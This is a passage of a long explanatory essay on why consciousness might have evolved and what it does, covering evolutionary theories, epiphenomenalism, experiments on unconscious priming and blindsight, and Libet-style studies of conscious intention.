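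An animal would benefit from a stable model, but that doesn't explain why the model should be felt. Some robot vacuum cleaners build a map of a room and correct it for their own movements, and few people think that this gives them experiences. Merker answers that experience depends on the particular way the model places a body within a world. He may be right, but he would need to explain why that arrangement produces a feeling.

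*Consciousness is all you need* (Stewart, 2026) similarly argues that consciousness first evolved to let animals coordinate their bodies with their surroundings without much trial and error. Someone threading a needle for the first time has to watch closely, and Stewart thinks that picture-like representations of the hand and needle "light up" in experience for a subject that uses them to guide the movement. D.F. apparently posted her card without any such picture of the slot's angle, although posting things was presumably familiar to her. Stewart proposes testing the theory by building the same arrangement into an AI system. If the system became more adaptable, that would show that the arrangement is useful, but we would still have to find out whether the system experienced anything.

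### Learning without limits

In 2025 the Royal Society published a theme issue on why consciousness evolved. In their introduction, Fitch and colleagues sort the proposed functions by time. Experience might prepare an animal for the future, help it choose between options now, or put its recent past into a coherent order.

Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg's theory belongs to the first group. They think that the best sign of experience in an animal is "unlimited associative learning". Many simple animals can learn that a single signal predicts food or danger. An animal with unlimited associative learning meets more demanding criteria:

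- It can learn about a new combination of features as a whole, and not just about each feature separately.
- It can build on what it has learned, so that a signal for food can itself make another signal attractive.
- It can connect two events with a gap between them.
- It can change its mind about the value of something when circumstances change.

The learning is "unlimited" because the number of possible combinations is so large. Twenty features that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations, and no animal could inherit a separate response to each. Jablonka and Ginsburg argue that such learning requires several abilities widely associated with consciousness, including selective attention, combining information from different senses, and assigning value to things. They find this learning in vertebrates, in some arthropods (the group that includes insects and crabs),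 and in octopuses and their relatives. They think it first appeared in the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, and evolved more than once.

Other contributors to the issue doubt that they have drawn the line in the right place. Lars Chittka and his colleagues, who study insects, are sceptical that the function of consciousness is tied to associative learning. Léa Moncoucy and her colleagues cite research suggesting that people need consciousness even for some fairly limited kinds of learning.

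An ability can be a sign of experience without being what experience is for. Jablonka and Ginsburg explain well why animals that learn in this way would do well, and it is reasonable to look for experience in animals whose abilities resemble ours. But their reasoning starts from the fact that these abilities accompany experience in people. It doesn't explain why attention, memory and value should feel like anything when they occur together.

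### The burnt hand as an alarm

Newen and Montemayor, who also contributed to the theme issue, think it is a mistake to look for a single function of experience. Their "ALARM theory" divides experience into three kinds.

"Basic arousal" includes pain, hunger and thirst. It warns an animal that something in its body has gone outside the safe range, and makes it respond at once. They think basic arousal evolved first and does not require the cortex. In one experiment they cite, researchers electrically stimulated part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, in anaesthetised monkeys. The monkeys woke up and reacted to sights and to painful stimuli, but could not do tasks that required focused attention. When the stimulation stopped, they became unconscious again.

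"General alertness" is ordinary waking experience, in which an animal can concentrate on a sound and ignore a sight, or the reverse. Its function is to help the animal make more complicated decisions and learn which features of a situation matter.

"Reflexive consciousness" is a form of alertness in which an animal is aware of its own mental states or those of others. Newen and Montemayor think it makes long-term planning possible. They describe an experiment in which monkeys saw a picture and then waited. After the delay, they could either try to pick it out from four for a large reward or decline the test for a small one. The monkeys declined more often after long delays, as if they knew they had forgotten.

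Newen and Montemayor answer the most obvious objection to their theory, that people pull their hands off hot stoves before they feel any pain. They accept that survival reactions can happen unconsciously, and probably did so before pain evolved, but they argue that pain added advantages. A burned hand goes on hurting, so the person keeps it away from the stove and avoids using it while it heals. Pain also works as a general warning in new situations, and it can teach an animal to avoid something after a single bad experience.

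All of these would be useful, but a lasting signal can do the first two without anyone feeling it. A warning light in a car stays on until someone deals with the fault. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, but in the usual cases they also lack the signal from the nerves, so their injuries don't show that the feeling matters. A monkey might decline a memory test because part of its brain measures how strong a memory is, whether or not the monkey is aware of forgetting.

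Newen and Montemayor assume that experience has effects and ask what those effects are. They don't try to refute epiphenomenalism, which they think others have criticised convincingly. Their project is legitimate, but its success can't be used as evidence that experience has effects.

### Weighing one need against another

An animal may be hungry, cold and afraid at the same time, and has to compare needs that have little in common. Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch suggest in the theme issue that pleasantness and unpleasantness serve as a common currency for comparing them. A hermit crab deciding whether to swap shells, for instance, weighs many factors, and the weight it gives each one varies with the circumstances. Brown and Birch contrast the crab with the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose trade-offs are much more rigid and, they think, do not require experience.

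Suppose the animal in the cave values warmth at 4 points and breathing smoke at −9. Staying scores −5, so it should leave. If a predator outside makes leaving worth −12, it should stay. A common scale makes such comparisons possible, but the arithmetic doesn't require the smoke to hurt. Flexibility by itself doesn't explain why the animal feels these values, though Brown and Birch may be right that flexible trade-offs are a good sign of experience.

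Moncoucy and her colleagues add that once animals had feelings, they began to pursue pleasure for its own sake. Most animals know what they like without knowing anything about their chances of reproducing. This would help explain why they sometimes pursue pleasures that harm them. Chittka and his colleagues describe fruit flies that seek out alcohol when they have no opportunity to mate, even though drinking it shortens their lives.

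Antonella Tramacere's proposal in the same issue is easier to check. She suggests that time seems to slow down in emergencies because the mind fits more processing into each second, which helps people act well. In 2007, Chess Stetson and his colleagues dropped volunteers backwards from a tower into a net. The volunteers remembered their own falls as lasting longer than other people's, but they were no better than usual at reading rapidly flickering numbers. This suggests that the slowing may come at least partly from how people remember danger.

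The Ukrainian news site Futuro reports a more recent theoretical paper in *Frontiers in Neuroscience*, in which Jeff Stibel argues that experience arose to settle conflicts between an organism's needs when its life was at stake. He doesn't think it is simply a result of high intelligence. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Consciousness may have evolved to solve a problem*, writes that this implies today's AI systems, however capable, lack the stakes that would make them conscious.

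Stibel describes conflicts like Morsella's but puts more weight on what an organism stands to lose. That risk may explain why living things need a way to settle conflicts, but bacteria also risk death. As Fitch and colleagues note in summarising Brown and Birch, bacteria make simple trade-offs as they move towards or away from chemicals, and nobody needs to suppose that they feel anything. So being at risk is not enough for experience, and it is unclear what else is needed. Even if experience began as a means of self-preservation, it could still contribute to intelligence now, just as feathers evolved before flight but now help birds fly.

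### Useful or felt?

In *Pondering "consciousness"*, a short critique signed jointly with ChatGPT, Harnad complains that almost every paper in the theme issue offers evidence about which other creatures have feelings as if it explained why anything is felt at all. Researchers can study the first question only through what animals do and what happens in their brains. The second is Chalmers's hard problem. When Moncoucy and her colleagues describe pleasure as a way of assigning value, for example, they explain what the valuing achieves but take it for granted that it feels good.

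Harnad thinks feelings surely play a part in learning and decisions. His only objection is that nobody has explained how or why.

Biologists don't usually have to show that nothing else could have done a trait's job. Like the water in Block's hydraulic computer, experience could help animals choose even if something else could have done the same job. Showing that experience does help real animals choose would be enough to refute epiphenomenalism, but the evidence for these theories doesn't show that either. Every observation about breath-holding, hermit crabs or burnt hands is what we would expect if brain processes alone caused the behavior and experience only accompanied them.

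Fitch and colleagues think that finding a function for experience would discredit the idea of zombies. They argue that a creature whose pain did not hurt might pull its hand away and say "Ouch!", but would not learn to avoid the same danger later. But this creature behaves differently from us, so it is not a philosophical zombie, and interactionists can agree that we need pain to learn while still holding that zombies are possible. Fitch and colleagues admit that their approach could seem to beg the question, but they expect the mystery of experience to fade, as the mystery of life faded when biologists understood how living things work.

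Passive frame theory faced the same challenge. Morsella had compared experience to the internet, which lets two people argue but does not settle their argument. Liad Mudrik asked why the connection between unconscious systems has to be felt if those systems do all the work of settling conflicts. Wolfgang Prinz objected that we can know two things go together without understanding why each requires the other. We can see how the shape of a leg suits it for walking, but not how feeling makes anything suited to combining urges.

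Morsella and colleagues reply that evolution often doesn't produce solutions that we can easily imagine. An animal might have combined its urges without experience, but they say that we do not. They compare experience to the enzyme in saliva that breaks down starch. We can know what the enzyme is for without knowing how it works or why something else didn't evolve instead. They accept that their theory does not explain how physical processes produce experience.

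The comparison would be convincing if we could test experience as we test the enzyme. As they acknowledge, we can watch the enzyme break down starch in a dish, but we can't add experience to a set of urges and watch it combine them.

The psychologist Susan Blackmore questions the assumption that experience needs a function of its own. In her commentary, she asks "What if consciousness has no function?" and distinguishes two readings of the popular theory that the brain broadcasts some information widely to its different systems. On the first, information that wins the competition to be broadcast also becomes conscious, so we have to ask what the consciousness adds. On the second, which she finds in the work of Stanislas Dehaene and Daniel Dennett, being conscious just means being broadcast. Dennett called this "fame in the brain". Being famous is the same as being widely known, so it would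 be odd to ask what fame does that being widely known does not.

Morsella and colleagues seem to misunderstand Blackmore's position when they describe it as epiphenomenalist. If experience is the broadcasting, it has all the effects the broadcasting has, and no others. Blackmore thinks consciousness evolved simply because perception, memory, learning and other useful abilities did.

This is the only reply that fully meets the demand to explain why the function must be felt, because it leaves no separate feeling to explain. It will not persuade anyone who thinks a brain could broadcast information without feeling anything, and the observations of animals' choices cannot settle that disagreement. Those who accept the reply still have to find out which process experience is. If experience is only the frame that Morsella describes, it affects what people do without helping them reason. If it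 is the wider broadcasting that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed, it also helps them learn, make decisions and find analogies.

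## How much thinking happens without awareness

If experience helps people think, they should think less well about things they don't consciously see. Psychologists have been testing this since at least 1884 by checking whether people respond to things they say they haven't noticed. Most modern experiments use healthy volunteers rather than patients such as D.F., so researchers first have to find a way to show something to people with normal eyesight without them consciously seeing it.

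### Hiding a number

In 1998, Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues flashed a number on a screen between two strings of random letters. If the number appears briefly enough, the letters "mask" it, and people see only the letters. A second number then appeared in plain view, and people had to say whether it was larger or smaller than five. They answered faster when the hidden number was on the same side of five as the visible one. A hidden 4, for instance, made people quicker to respond to a 1 than to a 9. This effect is called priming, and the hidden number is the "prime". Many laboratories have found similar effects with a wide range of stimuli, according to *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes*.

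A mask works only if the prime is very brief, but continuous flash suppression can hide a stimulus for several seconds. Researchers show one eye a still picture or some text while flashing rapidly changing patterns to the other eye, and for a while the person sees only the patterns. *The Uncontrust Database for Studies of Unconscious Semantic Processing and Attentional Allocation* (Schreiber, Stockart and Mudrik, 2025) catalogues 426 experiments on unseen stimuli. Most used masks, and 57 used continuous flash suppression.

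Researchers then have to check that people were unaware of the prime. They can ask people what they saw, often on a four-point scale from "no experience" to a clear image. Or they can ask them to guess something about the prime, such as whether it was larger or smaller than five. Someone who saw nothing should be right about half the time.

Both tests can be inaccurate. Two people with the same faint glimpse may describe it differently, because one says "yes" at the slightest hint and the other only when sure. Phillips and Block discuss this as the "problem of the criterion". Guessing tests partly avoid this problem, but people get tired and bored guessing about things they can hardly see. In 289 of the catalogued experiments, researchers tested awareness after the main task, when people may have been trying less hard.

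### How a weak test misleads

Suppose a volunteer sees the primes dimly and guesses right 55 per cent of the time. Someone who saw nothing would average 50 correct answers in 100 trials, with a standard deviation of 5. Guessing alone could therefore easily produce a score of 55, and the test will probably miss this person's awareness.

A group gives more information. If K people each make n guesses, the standard deviation of their average score under pure guessing is

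0.5 / √(K × n).

For 20 people doing 100 trials each, the standard deviation of the group's average score is about 1.1 percentage points if everyone is guessing. An average of 55 per cent would then be about four and a half standard deviations above chance, which luck would almost never produce. Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, recommend a test based on this calculation, together with one that detects people who score well below chance. Someone who sees the primes but mixes up the response buttons could score that low and cancel out another person's high score.

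Researchers looking for unconscious effects treat "we found no awareness" as "there was no awareness". A test that fails to detect awareness can therefore make them report an effect that isn't there, whereas in most studies an insensitive test makes researchers miss a real one. Lublinsky and colleagues applied five tests of awareness, two of them new, to 79 published effects from 15 papers. The tests gave the same result for 61 of the effects, so most of the conclusions didn't depend on the choice of test. In six cases only the two new tests detected awareness, but in three others they missed awareness that two of the older tests had detected.

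Small samples and short tests may be a bigger problem. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes an analysis of 67 experiments in which people learned to search familiar displays faster. None had found significant awareness of which displays were familiar. When Shanks and his colleagues pooled the data, they found a small but clear amount of awareness. On average, the original tests had only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size the researchers were looking for.

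Researchers often try to solve the problem by excluding everyone who scored above chance on the awareness test. But some of the people who remain saw the primes and were unlucky when they guessed. Shanks simulated 200 people whose average priming effect was 101 milliseconds. Those who scored at or below chance for awareness still showed an effect of 64 milliseconds, although the simulation contained no separate unconscious process. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which people with an extreme score on one measure tend to have a less extreme score on another.

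Tests can also be too strict. People sometimes guess correctly about primes they say they did not see, and Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024) argue in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* that unconscious processing can contribute to these correct guesses. They found that primes rated as invisible affected only people's fast responses, whereas visible primes affected slow responses too. If invisible primes can improve guesses, a researcher who requires guesses to be no better than chance will discard genuine cases of unconscious processing.

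### Is blindsight really blind?

The problem of the criterion also affects blindsight, the best-known evidence for unconscious vision. Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost first showed that some patients could locate things they said they couldn't see, and Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues gave the condition its name.

Phillips (2021) argues that these patients have conscious but badly degraded vision and are cautious about reporting it. A patient who has only a vague impression may honestly answer "no" when asked whether anything was there. If the patient then has to choose between "vertical" and "horizontal", caution no longer matters, and the vague impression is enough to guess better than chance. In support of this view, *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) cites studies in which blindsight seemed to disappear when patients could choose from several levels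 of awareness instead of just "seen" and "not seen".

Other results are harder for Phillips to explain. *The nature of blindsight* (2022) reports that patients say they are aware of things on their sighted side but not on their blind side, even when they identify both equally well. They are also better at telling two things apart than at saying whether anything is there, and the difference remains after researchers correct for the patients' caution in answering. In another experiment, a patient called G.Y. had to give the opposite of the correct answer, for example "right" when an arrow pointed left. He performed at chance, although he did well when asked for the correct answer. Even a vague conscious impression that the arrow pointed left should have helped him say "right".

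G.Y. was also bad at betting on his own answers. Dehaene's 2009 lecture on the limits of unconscious processing, *L'inconscient cognitif et la profondeur des opérations subliminales*, describes an experiment in which G.Y. said whether something had appeared on his blind side and then bet a small or large amount on being right. He was right on 141 of 200 trials, but only 52 per cent of his bets were advantageous. This is weaker evidence, because a cautious person who sees dimly may also be reluctant to place large bets.

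Phillips may be right about some patients and wrong about others. But even if G.Y. has no experience at all on his blind side, his abilities there are limited. He can choose between two answers, but he can't reliably apply an unusual rule to what he has detected, even though that takes only very simple reasoning.

### Sums that nobody sees

Some experiments seemed to show that people could do much more without awareness. Sklar, Hassin and colleagues (2012) used continuous flash suppression to hide phrases and sums, and concluded that people could read the phrases and solve the sums unconsciously.

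In their sixth experiment, 42 people had a sum such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" hidden from them and then read a visible number aloud. They were about 11 milliseconds faster when the number was the right answer, but only with subtraction. In a separate test of awareness, they said whether the first digit of a hidden sum was odd or even. Shanks points out that 34 of the 42 scored above chance and the average score was 65 per cent.

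Sklar and colleagues excluded 21 people who scored significantly above chance and four others who reported seeing the sums, leaving 17. Shanks then worked out how much priming to expect from these 17 if awareness and priming both depended on the same conscious information. To compare two measures with different units, statisticians express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. The expected score on one measure is then

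expected priming score = r × awareness score,

where r is the correlation between the two measures. Here r was 0.198, and the remaining people averaged −0.785 for awareness, so their expected priming score was −0.155. Converted back into milliseconds, this is an effect of about 7. The actual effect was about 15 milliseconds, but with only 17 people the uncertainty was large enough to just include 7.

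Shanks's calculation shows that the result could have arisen without any unconscious arithmetic, though the result fits his explanation only narrowly. In 2018, Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the same data. They found only weak evidence of priming, and no support for the claim that subtraction and addition gave different results. They judged the evidence for unconscious arithmetic inconclusive, and mentioned that another group had failed to replicate the original result.

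### Watermelons and basketball

In 2011, Liad Mudrik and her colleagues used continuous flash suppression to hide photographs, some of which contained an object that didn't belong, like a watermelon in a basketball game. People became aware of the odd photographs sooner than the ordinary ones. This suggested that their brains had related the object to the scene and detected the mismatch before they saw either.

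Moors and his colleagues could not replicate this result in 2016. Another experiment had found that an odd scene hidden by a mask slowed people's responses to whatever came next. Mudrik and Natalie Biderman tried to repeat it, and in 2018 they reported evidence against the effect. They did find that odd scenes took longer to process when people had briefly seen them, even if they hadn't noticed what was odd. In a draft paper on research methods, Stockart and Schreiber (2024) cite all three of these papers by Moors, Hesselmann, Biderman and Mudrik as examples of failed replications.

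The 2011 result would have been hard to interpret even if it had held up, because the time a picture takes to become visible may depend partly on how quickly people recognise it once they glimpse a piece of it. Lublinsky and colleagues left such experiments out of their reanalysis for this reason.

A replication could also miss a real effect if an odd scene speeds up some people and slows down others. In *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing*, Yaron, Faivre and colleagues (2025) looked for this in 26 effects that earlier studies had failed to find, using data from 470 people. They found no reliable sign of it. When they applied similar methods to 136 null results from other areas of psychology, they found some effects that had cancelled out, so the methods can detect such effects.

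### Choosing a car without thinking about it

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis claimed that people make complicated choices better if they stop thinking about them consciously. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 2006, people read about four cars, each described by either four or twelve features. Three-quarters of the best car's features were good. Some people then thought about the choice for four minutes, while others solved anagrams so that they couldn't. When the cars had twelve features, the people who had solved anagrams chose better. The researchers also found that shoppers who bought complicated products, such as furniture from IKEA, were happier with them later if they had thought less before buying.

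Dehaene points out that everyone in the car experiment had read the descriptions consciously, and that people doing anagrams could still have thought about cars now and then. Another research group suggested that four minutes of deliberation made people choose worse than they would have immediately. If so, the people who solved anagrams may have done better by keeping their first impression, without any unconscious thinking.

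In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and his colleagues repeated the experiment with 399 people under the conditions that supporters of the theory considered most favourable, and found that distraction gave no advantage. They also combined the results of earlier studies and found that only small ones had reported an advantage. Large effects that appear only in small studies are often due to chance, because researchers are more likely to publish a small study if its result is striking.

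There is no good evidence that people choose better when distracted. This doesn't show that they always choose better by deliberating, or that nothing useful happens when they take a break. Mathematicians such as Henri Poincaré described solutions coming to them after they had stopped working on a problem, though Poincaré had already spent a long time working on it consciously.

### One step, then two

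A lot of thinking consists of using the result of one step in the next. Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, tested whether people could do this with a digit they had not consciously seen. They masked a 2, 4, 6 or 8 and asked people to do one of four tasks, guessing if necessary:

- name the digit
- add two to it (or subtract two)
- say whether it was larger or smaller than five
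- add or subtract two, then say whether the result was larger or smaller than five

People did better than chance on each of the first three tasks but performed at chance on the last. Sackur and Dehaene concluded that people can carry out single operations unconsciously but need awareness to chain them together.

The most informative trials are those where a person can't get the right answer by skipping the addition. For example, 4 is smaller than five, but 4 + 2 is larger. Sackur and Dehaene found that when people could see the digits, their brains started comparing the original digit with five before finishing the addition. People had time to correct this, but with masked digits, any tendency to compare the wrong number could have cancelled out some correct answers.

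Errors also add up. As a simplified example, suppose each of two steps has two possible outcomes, and an unseen digit gives the right one 60 per cent of the time. The final answer is right if both steps go right or if two mistakes cancel out, so its probability is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

It would take about 2,500 trials to tell 52 per cent from chance with reasonable confidence. So chaining might fail because the information is weak, not because chaining requires awareness.

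de Lange, van Gaal and colleagues (2011), in *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making*, controlled for this better. They showed 16 people five arrows in a row and asked which way most of them pointed. The masks made the arrows either easy or hard to see. A separate experiment showed that single arrows of both kinds had about the same priming effect, 50 milliseconds for the clear ones and 55 for the others, so the signals seem to have been about equally strong at first.

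People were right 81 per cent of the time with clear arrows and 60 per cent with unclear ones. They could still combine the evidence from unclear arrows, reaching 73 per cent when all five pointed the same way. With clear arrows, they gave less weight to the last arrow if the early ones mostly agreed. With unclear arrows, they didn't do this and had little idea which of their answers were right.

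This suggests that the brain can repeat a simple operation on information that people are barely aware of, but that adjusting a strategy takes more awareness. It doesn't show what happens without any awareness, because people identified unclear arrows correctly 31 per cent of the time, and guessing among the six possibilities would have given about 17 per cent.

### Hassin's claim and the global workspace

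In 2013, Hassin argued that unconscious processes can perform every fundamental high-level function that conscious processes can. He reasoned that people can be conscious of only a little at a time, so they could hardly pursue all their goals if every important function needed consciousness. The claim seemed more plausible then than it does now. In the same year, *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* listed arithmetic, attention and cognitive control among the complex processes that might not require conscious perception.

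Critics of claims like Hassin's often mention an ability that seems to require consciousness almost by definition. *Definitely maybe* (Hesselmann and Moors, 2015) explains that the experiments on hidden phrases and sums were meant to answer this objection. If those experiments are unreliable, Hassin's claim loses some of its most impressive support.

Dehaene uses Baars's global workspace theory to explain why chaining operations needs awareness. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a "workspace", which keeps it active and broadcasts it to specialised systems that otherwise share little. Dehaene and his colleagues think this happens through a sudden, widespread burst of brain activity, which they call "ignition". A masked digit can set off the system that adds two or the system that compares numbers with five, but its effect fades too quickly for the result of the addition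 to reach the comparison system.

Dehaene adds that the workspace may make information more precise by letting evidence build up before passing it on. Long calculations need this precision because later steps magnify small early errors. If he is right, weak information and the lack of broadcasting are compatible explanations for the failure of chaining, because broadcasting is how the brain makes weak information strong enough to use.

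The theory also predicts that people can't hold unseen information in mind for long, but there is some evidence against this. *Nonconscious information can be identified as task-relevant but not prioritized* (2022) used continuous flash suppression to hide a shape from 32 people and asked them to remember its location for 5 to 15 seconds. It concluded that people could identify which unseen information was relevant but could not prioritize it in memory. If unseen information can last that long, conscious and unconscious thought may differ more in how flexibly people can use information than in how long they keep it.

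Newer brain-imaging evidence makes extensive unconscious processing less likely. A researcher may find that people can't identify a hidden face, but that their brain activity differs significantly between faces and houses. To show unconscious processing, the researcher must also show that brain activity distinguishes the pictures better than the person can, because a weak signal can pass one statistical test and fail another by chance. Streicher, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, made this comparison for 80 conditions from 16 studies. Brain activity did better than people in only eight, even though the researchers made choices throughout that favoured finding such an advantage.

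Other researchers think that such comparisons may miss real effects, because converting different measurements to the same scale can lose information. For *Studying unconscious processing*, Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025) brought together 32 experts with a wide range of views. The experts agreed on ten recommendations, including that researchers should test awareness both by asking people what they saw and by making them guess. They could not agree on nine other issues, including whether to make this kind of comparison.

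The evidence for simple unconscious priming seems fairly secure. *Unconscious response priming during continuous flash suppression* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2018) found that hidden arrows affected people's responses even on trials where they reported seeing nothing and could only guess which way the arrow had pointed. Claims that people can unconsciously read whole phrases, do multi-step sums or understand scenes have much less support.

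This doesn't mean that people consciously experience the steps of their reasoning. Nearly all these experiments hide the information that people have to think about. In everyday life, people are usually aware of the information but not of everything their brain does with it. Hassin could be wrong about hidden sums and still be right that a lot of intelligent work happens unconsciously. Stockart and colleagues' definition of unconscious processing excludes cases where people are aware of the information but not of how their brain processes it, and testing those cases requires different experiments.

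### Can an experiment isolate experience?

Even if people could do two-step sums only with digits they had seen, researchers would have to rule out every other difference between seen and unseen digits to show that the experience of seeing them was the cause.

The first difference is in the picture itself, because a digit that people can see has usually been on the screen longer or has a weaker mask. Researchers can avoid this by showing the same faint digit many times, so that people notice it on some trials and miss it on others. But something must still differ between those trials, such as how closely people were paying attention, and that could affect their arithmetic directly. De Lange and colleagues matched the strength of the signal, which helps make the early stages of processing similar, but they still found stronger brain activity for the clear arrows within a fraction of a second.

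Access is harder to keep constant in these experiments, where people count as unaware of a digit if they can't report it. As with blindsight, someone who can't report a digit has usually lost access to it too, so it would hardly be surprising if they couldn't reason with it. Stockart and colleagues deliberately define awareness by what people can report, and take no position on whether experience can occur without access.

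To find out whether experience helps beyond access, we would need two groups of trials in which people could use the digit equally well but experienced it in only one group. Block's imaginary patient with superblindsight would be ideal for this. But if we found such a patient, we would have to rely on his own reports of his experience, and Phillips could still suspect that he saw more than he admitted.

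Even that experiment would not refute epiphenomenalism. If people reason better about digits they see, epiphenomenalists can say that the brain activity that causes the experience also improves the reasoning. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the experience while keeping the whole brain state the same, which is no more feasible here than it was with the cook's pain.

If researchers could identify the brain process that produces the experience of seeing a digit, they could try to disrupt it while leaving attention, signal strength and as much access to the information as possible intact. If people then found it harder to do sums, a physicalist who thinks the experience is that process could conclude that experience contributes to arithmetic. An epiphenomenalist would accept the data but attribute the effect to the process alone.

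## Whether conscious decisions and plans cause actions

In the early 1980s, the physiologist Benjamin Libet tested whether people become conscious of a decision to move before or after their brains begin to prepare the movement. Many writers have taken his results to show that conscious decisions have no effect.

### Libet's clock

The experiment relied on the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical brain activity that electrodes on the scalp pick up before a self-initiated movement. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had described it in 1965. It is too faint to study in a single movement, so researchers record many movements, line up the recordings by the start of each movement, and average them.

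Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, reported results from five students. Each trial went like this:

1. The student watched the centre of a screen while a spot of light circled it like the second hand of a clock, taking only 2.56 seconds to go round.
2. After one full turn, the student flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. In most sessions, the experimenters asked them to let the urge appear by itself, without planning when to move.
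3. Electrodes recorded activity in the brain and in the muscles of the forearm.
4. A few seconds later, the student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

The students did this in series of 40 movements. When they said they had planned none of them, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. They reported feeling the urge about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, which was about 350 milliseconds after the readiness potential began. When they had done some loose planning, the readiness potential began about a second before the movement, but the reported urge came at nearly the same time as in the unplanned series.

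The experimenters checked how accurately the students could use the clock by giving them weak electrical pulses on the hand at unpredictable times. On average, the students thought the pulses came about 50 milliseconds earlier than they did. Correcting for this error puts the urge at about 150 milliseconds before the movement. The students also thought they had moved about 85 milliseconds before their muscles became active. Libet and colleagues suggested that the students were noticing the brain's command to the muscle.

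### Does a late urge do nothing?

According to *Volition and the Brain*, Libet reasoned from the principle that causes must precede effects. The argument that people usually draw from his experiment goes like this:

1. The brain activity that leads to the movement begins before the person is aware of any urge.
2. A cause cannot come after its effect.
3. Therefore, the urge did not start that brain activity.
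4. Therefore, the urge had no effect on the movement.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth doesn't. The urge still came before the movement, so the early activity could have caused the urge, which then caused the movement. The fourth step also requires something that the order of events doesn't show, which is that the early activity leads to the movement by a route that bypasses the urge, just as a drop in air pressure causes a storm without acting through the barometer.

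The argument also assumes that no earlier conscious state mattered. *The performance of mind* (2026) points out that the participants had consciously decided to flex their fingers before any readiness potential began. They had listened to the instructions and agreed to follow them, leaving only the exact moment undecided.

Libet didn't accept the fourth step either. The 1983 paper allowed that conscious deliberation might control less spontaneous actions, and that people might consciously veto an urge in the time left before the movement. *Do We Have Free Will?* (Libet, 1999) cites an experiment in which people prepared to move at an agreed time but stopped themselves 100 to 200 milliseconds beforehand. They showed a large readiness potential even though they didn't move.

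If the readiness potential can occur without a movement, as it did in this experiment, it isn't enough to produce one. The experiment is weaker evidence about the veto, because the participants knew all along that they were going to stop and so may never have intended to move. Libet also suggested that a conscious veto might not need any unconscious brain activity before it. He had no evidence for this, and his own earlier work suggested that people become aware of something only after about half a second of suitable brain activity.

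In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and his colleagues reported a test of whether people could cancel a movement when the signal to stop came as a surprise. They trained a computer to detect readiness potentials as they happened and turn on a stop light. People could usually cancel the movement unless the light came on less than about 200 milliseconds before it began. One researcher told a meeting of the Neurophilosophy of Free Will Consortium that they no longer took early brain signals as evidence of unconscious decisions, partly because people can still abort a movement after a readiness potential appears.

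### How reliable are the times?

Libet's experiment on five students has been very influential. Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*, combined 43 studies published between 1983 and 2019, with 804 people in total. On average, brain activity began 479 milliseconds before the reported urge, and the urge came 122 milliseconds before the movement. This confirms the order Libet found. But only six studies, with a total of 53 people, measured the gap between brain activity and urge, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for that gap ran from 344 to 614 milliseconds.

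The order may also depend on which brain signal we measure. Braun and colleagues mention a 2002 experiment in which the urge to move came before the lateralised readiness potential, which shows the brain preparing to move one particular hand.

When people say they felt the urge to move depends partly on how researchers ask them. People who answered with a mouse or keyboard put the urge 131 milliseconds before the movement, but people who answered aloud put it only 56 milliseconds before. In two of the studies that Braun and colleagues describe, people who had already practised timing their movements said the urge came clearly earlier than the movement. People who started by timing the urge put it at about the same time as their awareness of moving. This suggests that people partly work out afterwards when the urge must have happened.

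Other experiments have found that people become aware of an intention much earlier. In 2008, Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett played tones at random moments and asked people to cancel a movement if they were already thinking of making it when a tone sounded. From the movements that went ahead, they estimated that people could become aware of an intention about 1.4 seconds before acting. In *Action fluency and conscious intention*, Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) studied 51 people and also found that conscious intention emerged more than a second before the action.

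Libet's students may have been reporting a definite urge, while people interrupted by a tone can report a vague inclination. But if people can be conscious of an intention a second or more before they move, we can't be sure that the readiness potential comes before the intention. The early build-up also may not be the inclination they notice. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, concluded that the early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move.

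### Guessing the button seven seconds early

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) examined which of two movements people chose, whereas Libet had studied when they moved. People lay in a brain scanner and pressed a left or right button whenever they felt like it. The letter on a screen changed every half-second, and afterwards people said which letter they had seen when they decided.

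A computer program then looked for patterns of brain activity that went with left or right. Soon and colleagues found such patterns in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex up to 10 seconds before people were aware of deciding. (The scanner detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind the brain activity, so the 10 seconds includes an allowance of about three seconds for the delay.)

The predictions were not very accurate. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* puts the success rate of such predictions at 55 to 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If the brain had already made the decision seven seconds earlier, and the scanner could detect this clearly, we would expect much better predictions. The early activity might instead be a slight leaning towards one button, which people could still go against.

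The leaning might come from the previous trials. People are bad at choosing randomly and often switch buttons too much or too little. In 2012, Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed that a program could predict choices of this kind from people's earlier button presses about as well as from brain activity.

### Random fluctuations that reach a threshold

In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that the readiness potential might not be the start of a decision at all. In their model, activity in the brain's movement areas drifts up and down, and a movement begins when it happens to reach a threshold. If x is the level of activity, its change over a short time Δt is

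Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise.

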